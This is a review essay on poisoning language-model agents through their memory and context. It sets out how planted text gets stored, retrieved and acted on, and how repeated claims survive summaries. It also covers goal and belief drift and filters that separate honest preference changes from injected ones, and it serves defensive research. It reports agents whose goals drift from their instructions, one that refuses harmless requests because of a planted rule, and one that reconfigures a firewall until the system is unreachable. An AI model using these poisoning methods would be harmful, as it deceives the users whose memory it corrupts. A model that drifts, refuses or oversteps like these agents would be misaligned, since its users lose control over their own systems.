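The 2025 survey *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* lists gradual poisoning over several learning cycles as a subject for future research, so direct measurements on large, continually trained models were still scarce then. Some later work examines the rules for when a learner retrains and on what data.

Many streaming systems include a drift detector, which resets or retrains the model when a rise in errors suggests that conditions have changed. *Online AutoML* (2026) studies this in networks of connected devices, with three common drift detectors and an attacker who adds noise or wrong labels at various rates. The resulting errors may set off a false drift alarm, causing the system to discard its model too early. If the purchasing assistant had a similar rule, an outsider might be able to make it discard its 100 honest estimates instead of having to outweigh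 them.

In *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (2026), the defender retrains a malware detector on the samples that differ most from past data, because those seem to contain the most new information. The attacker cannot change the labels, so they supply harmless programs that carry a hidden pattern, and the detector learns to associate that pattern with harmless software. This retraining rule selects unusual inputs, whereas an acceptance radius excludes them. If a defender uses only one of these rules, the attacker can work out which kind of input to send.

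How often the model is retrained also affects these attacks. The Abilene attacker needed a new model each week so that the next increase would look small. According to Kravchik and colleagues, an attacker who doesn't know the schedule can estimate the longest likely interval between retrainings and space the poisoning further apart than that. An irregular schedule therefore slows the attack but doesn't stop it.

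Recent theory focuses on how often an attacker can interfere. *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks* analyses a defence that checks each task against others, and proves that learning still converges if the number of poisoned tasks grows more slowly than the total. An attacker who has poisoned 10 of the first 100 tasks and 100 of the first 10,000 fits that condition, but one who poisons 5% of tasks indefinitely does not. A seller who keeps publishing reviews is closer to the second case. A boiling-frog attack requires an attacker who adjusts the poison along the way rather than choosing all of it at the start, and the guarantees in *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* cover this kind of attacker.

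### Memory length, dimension and physical limits

The web-filter and classifier results seem to disagree about long memories because the attacks begin at different times. The averaging detector already holds n honest points when the attack begins. A learner that keeps everything is then the hardest to move, because each new input counts for less. In Wang and Chaudhuri's classifier tests, the most vulnerable learner was the one whose steps shrank in proportion to 1/t, as the averaging detector's do. There the attacker can alter the very first examples, when the learner's steps are up to 400 times as large as at the end, so later honest examples do little to correct the early poison.

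Keeping all past data also does little to slow an attacker whose goal is close. An attacker can achieve a displacement of 0.18 radii, the distance of the farthest exploits, against a fixed-window learner with inputs equal to 18% of its stored data. The logarithmic formula gives about 20% for a learner that keeps everything.

The water-plant detectors had a second kind of window, the number of consecutive readings they examined at once. Kravchik and colleagues found that lengthening this window made poisoning harder for the seven SWaT attacks.

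| Readings examined together | Attacks hidden by the simpler method | Median poisoning samples in successful attacks | Attacks hidden by the gradient method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 of 7 | 1 | 6 of 7 |
| 10 | 6 of 7 | 2.5 | 5 of 7 |
| 20 | 6 of 7 | 8.5 | 5 of 7 |
| 30 | 6 of 7 | 17 | 4 of 7 |

The longer windows lowered the detector's overall accuracy score by only 2 to 4%. Running a short-window and a long-window detector side by side worked even better, at least on artificial signals. For the larger of two test attacks, poisoning took 8 samples against the short-window detector alone, 5 against the long-window detector alone, and 62 against the two together, because the same false readings had to get past both.

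Having many dimensions weakened the web filter's defense, while extra sensors helped the defender of the water plant. Kloft and Laskov needed about 250 dimensions to capture 99% of the variation in their web requests, and with that many, discarding the nearest point gives little protection. The likely reason for the difference is that the web attacker wrote the whole request and so controlled every dimension, while the water plant attacker could falsify only one sensor. The flow meter and the pump still showed their true values, and a false water level had to agree with both.

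Physical limits constrained the attacker most when the plant could respond to false readings. Kravchik and colleagues also attacked a simulated chemical plant, the Tennessee Eastman process, where automatic controllers react to every reading. All four attacks succeeded, with between 4 and 11 poisoning samples, and any remaining alarms came only just before the plant shut down. But these attacks took far more work than those on recorded data, because the controllers responded to the false readings by opening and closing valves, which changed other readings and could expose the poisoning or shut the plant down too soon. The researchers needed one extra model to predict those reactions and another to choose a safe moment for each step. Their gradient method, which had worked on recorded data, was too unstable to use.

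Only some parts of an agent's memory have such limits. If reviews falsely say that a supplier delivers within two days, the company's own delivery dates will contradict them. The weight the agent gives to price must stay between 0 and 1, but no invoice or delivery record can show whether it should be 0.8 or 0.5.

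## How outside text enters and builds up in a language-model agent's memory

In an assistant that keeps its memory as written notes, a sentence on a supplier's web page can affect a later purchase only if it gets through three stages: the agent writes it into memory, retrieves it in a later session, and uses it in the decision. *Hidden in Memory*, the study of "sleeper" memories, expresses this in two equations:

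$$M' = M \cup W(U, M)$$

$$y = G(U', R(U', M'))$$

In the first equation, U is everything the agent receives in today's session, including any documents, and W is the part of the system that picks out what to store. Adding W's output to the existing memory M gives M′. In the second, U′ is a request in some later session, R selects the stored items that seem relevant, and the language model G produces the response y from the request and those items. The attacker supplies only part of U and is not involved in the later session.

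Because each stage depends on the one before, the chance of success is a product:

$$P(\text{success}) = P(\text{written}) \times P(\text{retrieved} \mid \text{written}) \times P(\text{used} \mid \text{retrieved})$$

If the three factors are 0.9, 0.9 and 0.8, the attack works 65% of the time. If a defence cuts the first to 0.05 and the other two stay the same, the attack works less than 4% of the time. A high success rate at one stage is therefore weak evidence that the whole attack will work.

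### Writing: what the agent decides to keep

*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes four ways an agent can write memories. The agent may obey an explicit request to remember something. It may follow its developers' standing policy of saving whatever seems useful. It may summarize a conversation that has grown too long and save the summary. Some agents also turn a finished task into a reusable procedure, called a skill. Only the first route needs an instruction in the outside text. A plausible statement can be enough for the other three, such as a product page's claim that cheap gloves fail inspection.

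*Hidden in Memory* tested strong attacks, in which text is written to make the assistant store a particular false memory. The researchers paired each of 700 false memories with a document, such as a news article, a legal filing or a piece of code. Of the false memories, 500 concerned the user's preferences, beliefs or style of conversation, and 200 concerned actions, such as which tool to use. An automated search improved the attack text by trial and error, and the researchers reused the result across documents. In a separate test of later use, they placed 400 of the false memories in a store with genuine ones and started a new session.

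| Model | False preference or belief stored | False instruction about actions stored | Retrieved instruction acted on in a related task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 97.0% | 83% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 91.5% | 79% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 6.5% | 60% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | 67.0% | 89% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0% | 81.0% | 82% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 96.2% | 88.5% | 80% |

The storage figures are for assistants that write their own memories with a memory tool. A cruder attack that put the false memory inside an invented user review succeeded 4.2% of the time on GPT-5.5, 62.8% on Kimi and 79.0% on DeepSeek. For some models, then, nearly all of the attack's success came from the optimisation, while others often stored false memories without it.

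Claude Sonnet 4.6 often refused to store the false instructions. When the attack failed on other models, they tended to ignore it instead. The software around the model also affected how often the attack worked. When a separate program decided what to remember after the conversation, the attack's success rate for preferences and beliefs fell from 99.8% to 75.0% on GPT-5.5 and from 64.2% to 13.6% on Claude. GPT-5.5 also resisted the attack better when it had the document formatting and memory tools of a Claude-style or Gemini-style assistant.

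Developers can tell the assistant not to form memories from outside documents. A plain instruction stopped the attack completely on Gemini, but GPT-5.5 still stored 94.6% of the false preferences and beliefs. An automatically refined version lowered Kimi's rate to 6.2%, but the rate rose to 64.6% after the attacker optimised against the new wording. Marking outside text as untrusted and adding a reminder worked better on Kimi, which stored 4.8% before the attacker adapted and 3.2% afterwards, but DeepSeek still stored 67.4% after the attacker adapted.

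Those markings depend on the system knowing which text came from outside. Microsoft found attempts in email traffic that used links behind "Summarize with AI" buttons. Clicking one opens the user's own assistant with a prefilled request for a summary and for a lasting memory that favours the company that placed the button. The request arrives through the same channel as the user's own messages, so a rule to trust the user and distrust documents could let it through. Free tools for adding these buttons to websites made the method easy to copy, and their providers advertise it as a way to gain visibility in AI answers. After adding protections to its own assistant, Copilot, Microsoft could no longer reproduce several previously reported behaviours.

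A filter that checks text before it enters memory can miss attacks that contain no instruction. Dash and colleagues tested PromptArmor, a defence in which a large language model checks incoming text for injected instructions. It caught 84% of attacks with recognisable signs, such as a command to remember something, but only 42.5% of those that looked like ordinary facts or records of past work. Retraining or adapting detectors did not solve this. Afterwards, one detector, PIGuard, caught both kinds at almost the same rate, but it still caught fewer than half of each.

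### Retrieval: which notes the model sees

A stored memory affects a later session only if the system gives it to the model. Some assistants load every memory into every conversation, so a planted memory always reaches the model. Others search for notes that resemble the current request. In *Hidden in Memory*, a separate model chose the relevant memories, and it retrieved planted memories for 90 to 98% of related requests and 3 to 18% of unrelated ones. A false note about glove suppliers would seldom come up when the company books a flight, but it would usually come up when the company buys gloves, which is when an attacker selling gloves needs it to.

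Dash and colleagues' tests of two agents show how much the way an agent retrieves its memory matters. Hermes, an agent from Nous Research, copies its memory into the model's instructions at the start of each session. OpenClaw, an agent that people control through messaging apps, looks in its memory only when the model calls a search tool. On average, 64.7% of successfully planted entries influenced a later session on Hermes, compared with 17.4% on OpenClaw. Both agents ran on the same model, GPT-OSS-120B, so the gap isn't due to a difference in models.

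Searching by similarity can also give an attacker influence out of proportion to their share of the memory. *MemoryGraft* (Srivastava and He, 2025) tested a data-analysis agent running on GPT-4o with 110 records in its memory. Ten of them (9%) described unsafe shortcuts as successful past work, and the other 100 were sound. The agent built this store while processing a document from the attacker. Over 12 ordinary requests, it retrieved 48 records, of which 23 (47.9%) were planted. Random selection would have retrieved four or five planted records.

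Suppose 100 notes each imply a price weight of 0.8 and ten planted notes each imply 0.4. The average of all 110 is 0.76. If planted notes make up 47.9% of what the assistant reads, the average of what it reads is 0.61, which is about five times as far from 0.8.

The planted records were retrieved so often because Srivastava and He wrote them to resemble common requests, and because the agent combined two searches, one for shared words and one for similar meaning, and a record had to rank highly in only one. The researchers wrote all the records and all 12 requests, so 47.9% is evidence of what an attacker who can predict the user's requests might achieve, but a poor estimate of what usually happens. The experiment also measured only what the agent retrieved, not how often it then took the unsafe shortcut. As a defence, Srivastava and He suggest having the agent sign the records of tasks it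 has actually completed and ignore unsigned ones, but they did not test this.

A system can also store a false item perfectly and then fail to retrieve it. *MemoryDojo* compared five memory systems. In one banking run, the system Graphiti stored the planted text word for word as part of a past session. But Graphiti answers searches with short facts about how things are related, and the facts it returned did not include the planted text. Across the same-domain tests, Graphiti stored the unoptimised item in 98% of runs but retrieved it in only 33% of later tasks. A-MEM, which searches notes on whole sessions, stored it about as often and retrieved it in 90% of later tasks.

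### Use: one sentence can decide an action

A retrieved sentence has no fixed weight in the assistant's decision, unlike an input to a running average. If the assistant reads nine notes about comparing prices and one saying that the company must buy from a particular supplier, it may follow that one because it is the most specific or forceful.

In *Taming OpenClaw*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) planted a single invented rule in OpenClaw's memory. In later sessions, the agent cited the rule and refused harmless requests. This case study shows that the effect is possible, but not how often it occurs.

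*Hidden in Memory* reports that models that had retrieved a false instruction did what the attacker intended in 60 to 89% of related tasks, depending on the model. For false preferences and beliefs in ordinary conversation, the range was 42 to 85%. In unrelated tasks, the rate was at most 17%. The researchers found that a false memory worked best when it looked like useful background, such as a preference or a requirement of the job, because the model could follow it and still appear to be doing what the user asked.

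That makes the third stage hard to defend. A model that ignored every remembered preference would be safe from false ones, but its memory would be useless. A model can instead detect when a note conflicts with the request or is unrelated to it, and the low rates on unrelated tasks suggest that models often do.

For related requests, the whole attack succeeded in 41.0 to 73.9% of tests on preferences and beliefs and 3.0 to 66.0% of tests on actions. Most of the variation on actions comes from the writing stage, since retrieval and use varied far less between models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 acted on 60% of the false instructions it retrieved, but it rarely stored one.

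These rates are higher than those in *MemoryDojo*. When a memory system in that study returned an unoptimised item, the agent carried out the attacker's aim 14 to 24% of the time. This rose to 29 to 64% after the researchers optimised the text for each memory system. The gap between the papers is probably mostly due to their tasks. *Hidden in Memory* paired each false memory with requests chosen to be close to it, while *MemoryDojo* counted every later task in a sequence, including many that had little to do with the attacker's aim.

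### Summaries and copies

Repetition is the first thing to accumulate in a text memory. Suppose the purchasing assistant reads four reviews saying that a more expensive brand of gloves lasted longer. It might first record that several reviewers found more expensive brands more durable, then shorten this to say that more expensive brands are more durable. When it later organises the summary around the user, it might write that the company prefers durable brands. Each version is a fair shortening of the previous one, but a claim by strangers has become a preference of the user. If one seller wrote all four reviews, the assistant has also counted one source as several.

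Dash and colleagues tested a version of this in one of their six classes of attack. The attacker repeated a claim across the agent's inputs, sometimes verbatim and sometimes in paraphrase, so that it would seem important when the agent compressed its history. The claim entered memory in 45.1% of cases on OpenClaw and 85.2% on Hermes, the highest rate for any class on Hermes. Once stored, it influenced a later session in 11.3% of cases on OpenClaw and 69.9% on Hermes. Multiplying the two rates for each system gives an overall success rate of about 5% on OpenClaw and just under 60% on Hermes.

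Hermes compresses its memory at only 2,200 characters, which makes it easier for outside text to trigger a summary. It also saves more freely than OpenClaw, storing invented facts with no instruction attached 64.5% of the time, against 8.3%. Across all six classes, the storage rate was 34.25% on OpenClaw and 66.67% on Hermes, an average of 50.46%. That average comes from 3,240 test cases but only one model and two agents, and it depends heavily on the choice of agents. For several kinds of content, including email and web pages, the tests gave the model the text directly, labelled as untrusted, instead of having the agent fetch it.

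Summaries can distort a claim as well as strengthen it, for instance by dropping an exception. This loss of detail sometimes hinders the attacker. In *MemoryDojo*, the system Mem0, which extracts short facts from each session, kept some trace of the attacker's unoptimised item in only 61% of runs, while the other four systems kept it in about 98% or more. Optimising the item for Mem0 raised its rate to 77%. Summarising can therefore filter out some of an attacker's text, but an attacker who knows how the summariser works can write text that is more likely to survive.

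Skills are another way a mistake can reinforce itself. In Hermes, a skill changes as the agent uses it, and the agent treats steps that ran without an error as confirmed. Dash and colleagues point out that a harmful step can also run without an error, so each use further confirms it, and later steps may come to depend on it. They succeeded in planting such a step in 58.3% of attempts, but they tested its effect in only one follow-up session, so its reinforcement over many uses is a prediction from the design.

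*MemoryDojo* followed memories over longer periods, using 155 sequences of tasks in office work, travel, banking and workplace chat, each 3 to 60 sessions long. The attack added one planted item to one tool result, with no further interference. If the agent followed the item in a later task, it could record that task in its notes and so create a new entry with the same content. In 40% of the cases where A-MEM returned planted content, at least part of it came from entries written or altered after the attack. For the optimised items, the share was 63%. Deleting the original note would have left these copies in place.

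With GPT-5.6-Luna as the model, the attacker's aim showed up in 8 to 21% of later tasks in the same field of work when the item was unoptimised, and in 9 to 46% when items were optimised. A stored sentence keeps its full wording until something rewrites or deletes it, unlike an input to a running average, which fades as later ones arrive. Even so, in the longer sequences that mixed different kinds of work, the effect weakened over time on four of the five systems. On Letta, which always keeps some of its memory in the model's context, it stayed at about 15% of tasks even after more than 30 sessions.

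In 31 of the sequences, first loading the memory with about 50 harmless past conversations cut the share of affected tasks to between 0 and 5.3%, and on Letta the attack stopped working altogether. This resembles the protection that old data gives a learner that never forgets, except that the harmless notes compete with the false one for retrieval instead of diluting it. The false note is still retrieved when a request matches it closely. On the system Memora, the attacker's aim appeared in only 5.3% of later tasks but at least once in 45% of the runs, which is enough for an attacker who needs to succeed only once.

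### Many items that each look harmless

None of the experiments so far is a boiling-frog attack. The closest match in the agent literature is objective drifting, one of five kinds of attack tested in *AgentLAB* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 644 attack cases in 28 simulated environments. In the paper's example, a shopping agent has instructions to favour low prices, and the attacker adds text to product descriptions and search results to promote another aim, such as favouring a particular brand. According to the paper, each addition looks harmless on its own, and the effect comes from their accumulation.

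The attack changed the agent's objective in 92.2% of cases on Qwen-3, 79.2% on GPT-4o, 73.7% on GPT-5.1, 67.4% on Llama-3.1, 15.8% on Gemini 3 and 5.3% on Claude 4.5. After such a change, an agent could stop prioritizing low prices even though its user wants them.

The individual items may not have been very weak, since the strategies included overriding the user's preferences and redefining the task. Jiang and colleagues also tested a defence that checks each piece of retrieved text for malicious instructions. It cut the attack's success rate from 73.7% to 7.8% on GPT-5.1 and from 79.2% to 13.3% on GPT-4o, which a check on single items could not do if every item looked harmless. Repeating the user's request at each step helped less, lowering the rate on GPT-5.1 to 31.0%.

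These figures also don't show that many small manipulations work better than one large one. AgentLAB compares the two only for a different attack, task injection, where the attacker wants the agent to do an extra job alongside the user's. Spreading that attack over several steps raised its success rate from 62.5% to 79.9% on GPT-4o and from 2.1% to 21.5% on GPT-5.1. Neither version succeeded on Claude 4.5. The multi-step attacker could also watch the agent's responses and adjust, so part of the gain may come from feedback and repeated attempts.

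The objective-drifting attack takes place while the agent works on a task, and AgentLAB limits each attack to 20 turns. The manipulation builds up in the context window (the text the model can process at once), not in persistent memory. Whether it lasts would depend on what the agent writes in its notes.

### Shifts in goals and beliefs without a planted memory

We can learn more about weak inputs from experiments on "goal drift", which were designed mainly to test whether agents stick to their instructions over long tasks. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, put language models in charge of a simulated investment fund. They gave each agent one goal in its instructions, either to maximise profit or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it owned. Over 30 simulated quarters, the agent received news stories and emails favouring the other goal. None of these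 contained an instruction to change goals, but an email might complain about the fund's direction, or an article might praise a competitor.

The main drift score compares how an agent invests with and without this pressure:

**drift = share of the budget invested according to the goal without pressure − share with pressure**

An agent that invests 80% of its budget in line with its goal when undisturbed, and 60% under pressure, has a drift score of 0.2. Given a simple statement of the goal, four models from 2024 scored between 0.51 and 0.93 when the goal was profit, and between 0.25 and 0.37 when it was low emissions. Telling the agent that the stated goal was its only one, and to ignore the other, significantly reduced drift for every model. With the best set-up, Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens (word fragments) of accumulated text.

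Drift also appeared without outside pressure. In another test, agents had instructions to pursue one goal temporarily and then return to their main one. The longer the temporary phase lasted, the more they tended to keep acting as they had during it. Arike and colleagues found evidence that agents increasingly copied the pattern of their earlier actions as the record of those actions grew. An outsider who can get an agent to make a few unusual purchases might therefore benefit from the record of those purchases, even after the text that prompted them is gone.

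Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the profit test in *Inherited Goal Drift*, with ten runs per model. Five newer models (GPT-5.1, GPT-5-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B) showed practically no drift over 30 steps, while the older GPT-4o-mini drifted. The researchers then gave the newer models the record of a run in which GPT-4o-mini had drifted, and had them continue it for ten more steps. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash adopted the drift and generally added to it. The versions of Gemini and Claude that reason before answering usually recognised the right goal but had trouble returning to it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini recovered consistently.

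All the models inherited the same drifted record, so the result is weaker evidence of how they would handle other histories. It is directly relevant to agents that share a memory or replace an old model with a new one. A model that passes every test of resisting pressure can still continue a pattern that a weaker model left in the notes.

In one of the longer tests, most models put new money into the right stocks but failed to sell the wrong ones, even though the instructions explicitly required them to use the whole budget, including existing holdings. GPT-5.1 was the only model that consistently removed all the drift within ten steps. An assistant that has gone back to giving price the right weight might similarly keep a supplier contract that it signed while giving price the wrong weight.

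Accumulated text also shifts language models' beliefs. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, asked models a question, had them read, research or discuss related material, and asked again. They counted a changed answer as a shift in stated belief. They also gave the models tasks in which choosing a tool or an action implied a position.

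After ten rounds of debate with another model about moral dilemmas and safety questions, GPT-5 changed 54.7% of its stated answers and 40.6% of its actions. The debates involved deliberate persuasion, and for the safety questions the researchers chose cases where the two models disagreed at the start. A reading test was closer to an agent's ordinary work. Six models read political texts of up to 80,000 words and answered 51 survey questions. Grok 4 changed 27.2% of its answers, Claude Sonnet 4 changed 18.4%, GPT-5 changed 13.5%, and GPT-OSS-120B changed 6.7%. The answers moved in the political direction of the text. When the models did their own web research, they changed fewer answers (1.7 to 10.8%), perhaps because the research agents kept short excerpts and summaries rather than whole documents.

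Geng and colleagues also varied how much the models read, from 5,000 to 80,000 tokens. Longer reading generally produced larger shifts with two conservative texts, but with two progressive texts the models either shifted early or did not shift at all. The models already leaned progressive on these questions, so they had more room to move in a conservative direction.

The most awkward result for a defender is that the shifts didn't consistently shrink when Geng and colleagues blanked out up to 200 of the sentences most similar in meaning to each survey question. If that holds more generally, a filter that removes statements about price could miss the text that changes how an assistant treats price. However, the test covered only two models and ten survey topics, and embedding similarity is a rough measure of which sentences matter.

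### Whether the drift keeps growing

*Drift No More?* (2025) reports that in long conversations, models drifted from the user's original instructions up to a point and then levelled off. If each nudge had added a little drift and nothing had counteracted it, the drift would have kept growing as long as the text kept coming. Reminding the models of their goal made them level off at a lower amount of drift.

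The paper explains this with a model in which random disturbances push the agent away from its goal while other forces limit the gap. A simplified version without the randomness is

**new gap = (1 − a) × old gap + b**

where b is the push at each turn and a is the fraction of the gap that the agent corrects. The gap stops growing when the two balance, at b/a. With b = 0.02 and a = 0.1, it settles at 0.2. A reminder that doubles the correction to a = 0.2 halves the gap to 0.1. An attacker who doubles the push doubles it again, so levelling off is not the same as being safe.

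The correction also depends on the model being able to read the original goal, as it can in these conversations and in the investment tests. When a priority is stored in memory, the original can be lost. If the assistant rewrites "price matters most" as "price and quality both matter", it returns to the new sentence in the next session. In the formula, a is then zero with respect to what the user first wanted, and the gap grows by b each time, as it did for the learner with a moving acceptance radius.

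An ambiguous request can also start this kind of drift. Deng and colleagues describe a case, with no attacker involved, in which a user asked OpenClaw for a basic security check. The agent changed the firewall and restarted services, taking steps that were each reasonable on their own, until the system was inaccessible.

### How much of the evidence concerns weak inputs

The studies differ in what the outsider supplies and in whether the effect has to survive from one session to the next.

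| Study | What goes in | Has to last between sessions | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Hidden in Memory* | One strong item | Yes | Storage, retrieval and later behaviour |
| *MemoryDojo* | One strong item | Yes | Behaviour over up to 60 sessions |
| Dash and colleagues | One attack per case, with repeated claims in one class of six | Yes | Storage and one later session |
| Srivastava and He | Ten planted records, delivered together | Yes | Retrieval only |
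| Jiang and colleagues, objective drifting | Many items, some of them forceful | No | Behaviour during a task |
| Arike and colleagues | Many indirect nudges | No | Investments over 30 steps |
| Geng and colleagues, reading | Long texts with no attacker | No | Answers and actions soon afterwards |

The large studies of persistent memory mostly test one strong input, while the studies with many weak inputs keep everything in a single running context. None of these studies gives an agent hundreds of mild items, each acceptable on its own, over many sessions and measures how far a stored priority moves. *MemoryDojo* lists repeated poisoning within a sequence as future work.

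AgentLAB's memory-poisoning test comes closest to combining the two. It can plant several invented preferences through an email, a piece of code and a product page, and the agent later retrieves them together as if they confirmed one another. This worked in 34.6 to 67.3% of cases, depending on the model. On Claude 4.5, it worked in 38.8% of cases, compared with only 5.3% for objective drifting. The gap can't be attributed to memory alone, because the memory test, unlike objective drifting, tries to make an agent do something it would normally refuse. Still, a model's resistance to pressure during a task is a poor guide to how it will treat similar content stored in its notes.

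## Why a filter cannot fully separate honest change from manipulation

Suppose the purchasing assistant has recorded that the company cares most about price, then receives a sentence saying that quality now matters more. The company may have changed its mind, or it may want better quality for a single order. An employee may have been joking after a batch of cheap gloves fell apart. Or a seller may have put the sentence in a document the assistant read. *CAPTURE* (Hossain, Shayoni and Morol, 2026) describes these four possibilities and points out that the agent can see the same words in every case.

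A filter that decides whether to store such a sentence can make two kinds of error. The false acceptance rate is the share of injected claims it accepts. The false rejection rate is the share of genuine updates it rejects, where a genuine update is a change that the user or another authorised person intends. Either error is easy to avoid alone. A filter that rejects everything has a false acceptance rate of 0 and a false rejection rate of 1, and a filter that accepts everything has the reverse. In both cases the rates add up to 1, as they do for a filter that accepts or rejects at random, so a useful filter has to bring the total below 1.

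### Deriving the lower bound

It is easy to record how long ago anything last confirmed the stored preference, and an old preference is more likely to be out of date. It is also easy to record whether the new claim arrived through the user's own messages, a tool's output, a retrieved document or a shared file. Neither clue is conclusive, because an attacker can choose when to plant a claim and a user can announce a real change in a shared document.

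Here is an invented example of what a filter limited to these two clues might face.

| What the filter sees | Share of genuine updates | Share of injected claims |
|---|---|---|
| User's channel, old preference unconfirmed for over 30 days | 25% | 5% |
| User's channel, confirmed within 30 days | 35% | 40% |
| Other channel, unconfirmed for over 30 days | 25% | 30% |
| Other channel, confirmed within 30 days | 15% | 25% |

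Injected claims can arrive through the user's channel because users sometimes paste in text that someone else wrote.

The total variation distance between the two columns is the largest difference between the two groups' combined shares in any set of rows. In this table, the first row alone gives the largest difference, 25% − 5% = 20%, so the distance is 0.2. A distance of 0 means the two groups look identical to the filter, and a distance of 1 means they never overlap.

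The distance limits what any filter can do with these clues. Let gᵢ and aᵢ be the shares of genuine and injected claims in row i, and let dᵢ be the probability that the filter accepts a claim in that row. Then

$$\text{false acceptance} = \sum_i d_i a_i, \qquad \text{false rejection} = 1 - \sum_i d_i g_i$$

and adding them gives

$$\text{total error} = 1 - \sum_i d_i\,(g_i - a_i)$$

The total is smallest when the last sum is largest. Because each dᵢ lies between 0 and 1, the sum is largest when the filter accepts every claim in rows where genuine updates have the larger share and rejects all other claims. This maximum equals the total variation distance.

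Now let the attacker choose the timing and channel of the injected claims, and write δ for the smallest distance that any feasible attacker can achieve. Against the worst such attacker,

$$\text{false acceptance} + \text{false rejection} \ge 1 - \delta$$

With δ = 0.2, the two error rates add up to at least 0.8, so a filter that accepts only 5% of injected claims must reject at least 75% of genuine updates. In the example, a filter that accepts only the first row has exactly these rates. A filter that accepts everything from the user's channel rejects only 40% of genuine updates but accepts 45% of injected claims. If an attacker could imitate genuine updates perfectly, δ would be 0 and the filter would do no better than the coin.

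The mathematics is standard. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2023), a set of lecture notes, uses the same distance to bound how well a statistical test can distinguish two hypotheses. Hossain and colleagues apply it to stored preferences. They also note that the true worst case may be worse than 1 − δ, because the best filter depends on the attacker's method, which the defender doesn't know when choosing a filter.

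The bound weights the two errors equally, but in practice the harm from each depends on how common attacks are. If 10 of every 1,000 contradicting claims are injected, the filter with error rates of 5% and 75% blocks nine or ten of them but also rejects about 740 of the 990 genuine updates. A company might accept that for changes to bank details, but probably not for changes to its glove preferences.

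### The bound on a matched sample

Hossain and colleagues measured this distance by pairing 480 simulated conversations containing a genuine update with 480 containing an attack. The conversations in each pair were matched on topic, kind of stored preference and position of the contradicting claim. The clues were elapsed time, divided into eight ranges, and channel, of which there were four, giving 32 combinations. The estimated distance between the two groups was 0.3354. For any filter using only those combinations, the rate of blocking genuine updates plus the rate of admitting attacks therefore had to be at least 0.6646 on this sample.

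Hossain and colleagues then tested a rule that accepts claims only from the user's channel. It accepted 20.83% of injected claims and rejected 45.63% of genuine updates. These error rates add up to 0.6646, which matches the lower bound to four decimal places. This suggests that fine-tuning a filter on the same two clues would gain very little, though the researchers do not take it as proof that the rule is the best possible outside their sample. The measurement used only one attack method, and an attacker who imitated genuine updates more closely would raise the lower bound.

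### What the rest of the history adds

A filter can also use everything that happened before the claim arrived. Two claims may come through the same channel, each 20 days after the old preference was last confirmed, but one may follow three complaints about torn gloves while the other follows no related event. The full history can't make the best possible filter worse, because that filter could ignore the extra information. It helps when it suggests that, among claims with the same channel and timing, some are genuine updates and others were injected.

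Hossain and colleagues found evidence of this in 12 of the 32 combinations. They also trained a separate classifier on the full histories, and it labelled 83.5% of the test cases correctly, with genuine and injected claims weighted equally. After allowing for sampling error, they estimated its true accuracy to be at least 80.7%. The two error rates would then total at most 2 × (1 − 0.807) = 0.386, well below the 0.665 for the two clues alone.

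This improvement assumes a fixed attacker. The proof above also holds when each "row" is an entire history, so a filter that sees everything still has a lower bound, with its own distance. An attacker who knows that the filter looks for earlier complaints can plant some. The extra detail gives the attacker more to imitate, so the worst-case distance can't shrink, but it may not grow. Hossain and colleagues do not estimate its size.

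### Testing the filters on simulated users

Hossain and colleagues' system, CAPTURE, tries to use the whole history. A small language model extracts possible preferences from each message or document. A trained component, the gate, then estimates what the user wants, accounting for the time between events. The gate can keep the old preference, add a new one, limit a preference to one context, replace it, set the claim aside until something corroborates it, or ask the user.

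The researchers also built the benchmark, D-PrefGuard, because existing tests included either users whose preferences changed or attacks, but not both. It contains 2,400 simulated conversations of 12 to 20 turns with 480 synthetic users. Some users keep their preferences throughout, while others change them suddenly, gradually, back and forth, or from one context to another. Other conversations contain attacks, requests that conflict with safety rules, or sarcasm, typos and weak hints. The main results come from 480 conversations with 96 users the system had not seen in training, and a different language model wrote the text of those conversations.

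In the table below, poisoning is the share of attacks in which an injected claim became available to the agent and then changed a response. Adherence is the share of genuine updates that the agent's responses followed. The last column gives the share of jokes, typos and weak hints that the system wrongly stored as active preferences.

| Method | Poisoning | Adherence to genuine updates | Ambiguous remarks stored |
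|---|---|---|---|
| Trust recent input | 51.6% | 85.7% | 41.2% |
| Replace old claims with new ones, keeping past versions | 34.8% | 81.5% | 24.1% |
| Trust only the user's channel | 20.0% | 74.1% | 19.6% |
| Transformer trained on the same labels as CAPTURE | 15.9% | 82.1% | 12.4% |
| CAPTURE | 11.5% | 83.5% | 8.9% |

The rule of trusting recent input followed the most genuine updates, but it also let through more than half of the attacks. Trusting only the user's channel cut poisoning to 20.0% and adherence to 74.1%. CAPTURE did better than the channel rule on both measures, which doesn't contradict the bound, because CAPTURE uses more than the two clues. (Nor can the figures in this table be added up and compared with 0.6646. They come from different sets of conversations and measure responses, not acceptances.)

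Most of the improvement seems to come from training on labelled examples. A Transformer, a common type of neural network, had a poisoning rate of 15.9% with the same labels and history but without CAPTURE's layered memory. CAPTURE's rate was 4.4 percentage points lower, a statistically significant difference. A company that wanted a similar filter would therefore need good examples of both honest change and manipulation. Even people find some of these cases hard. Three independent annotators labelled 720 events. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement was 0.78 on whether a claim was authentic and 0.67 on which of the six actions to take.

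The poisoning figures also leave out false claims that are in memory but have not affected a response. Counting every injected claim that became retrievable raises the rate from 20.0% to 27.5% for the channel rule and from 11.5% to 18.8% for CAPTURE. For an agent that keeps its memory for years, the higher rates may matter more.

### Text that the user pastes in

The channel rule has a weakness that its overall average doesn't show. It let through 4.8% of attacks that hid instructions in outside documents, compared with 7.0% for CAPTURE. But in another type of attack, the user copies a passage from an attacker's document into the conversation without knowing that it contains a planted claim, so the claim arrives through the user's channel. These attacks succeeded 43.6% of the time against the channel rule and 17.5% against CAPTURE.

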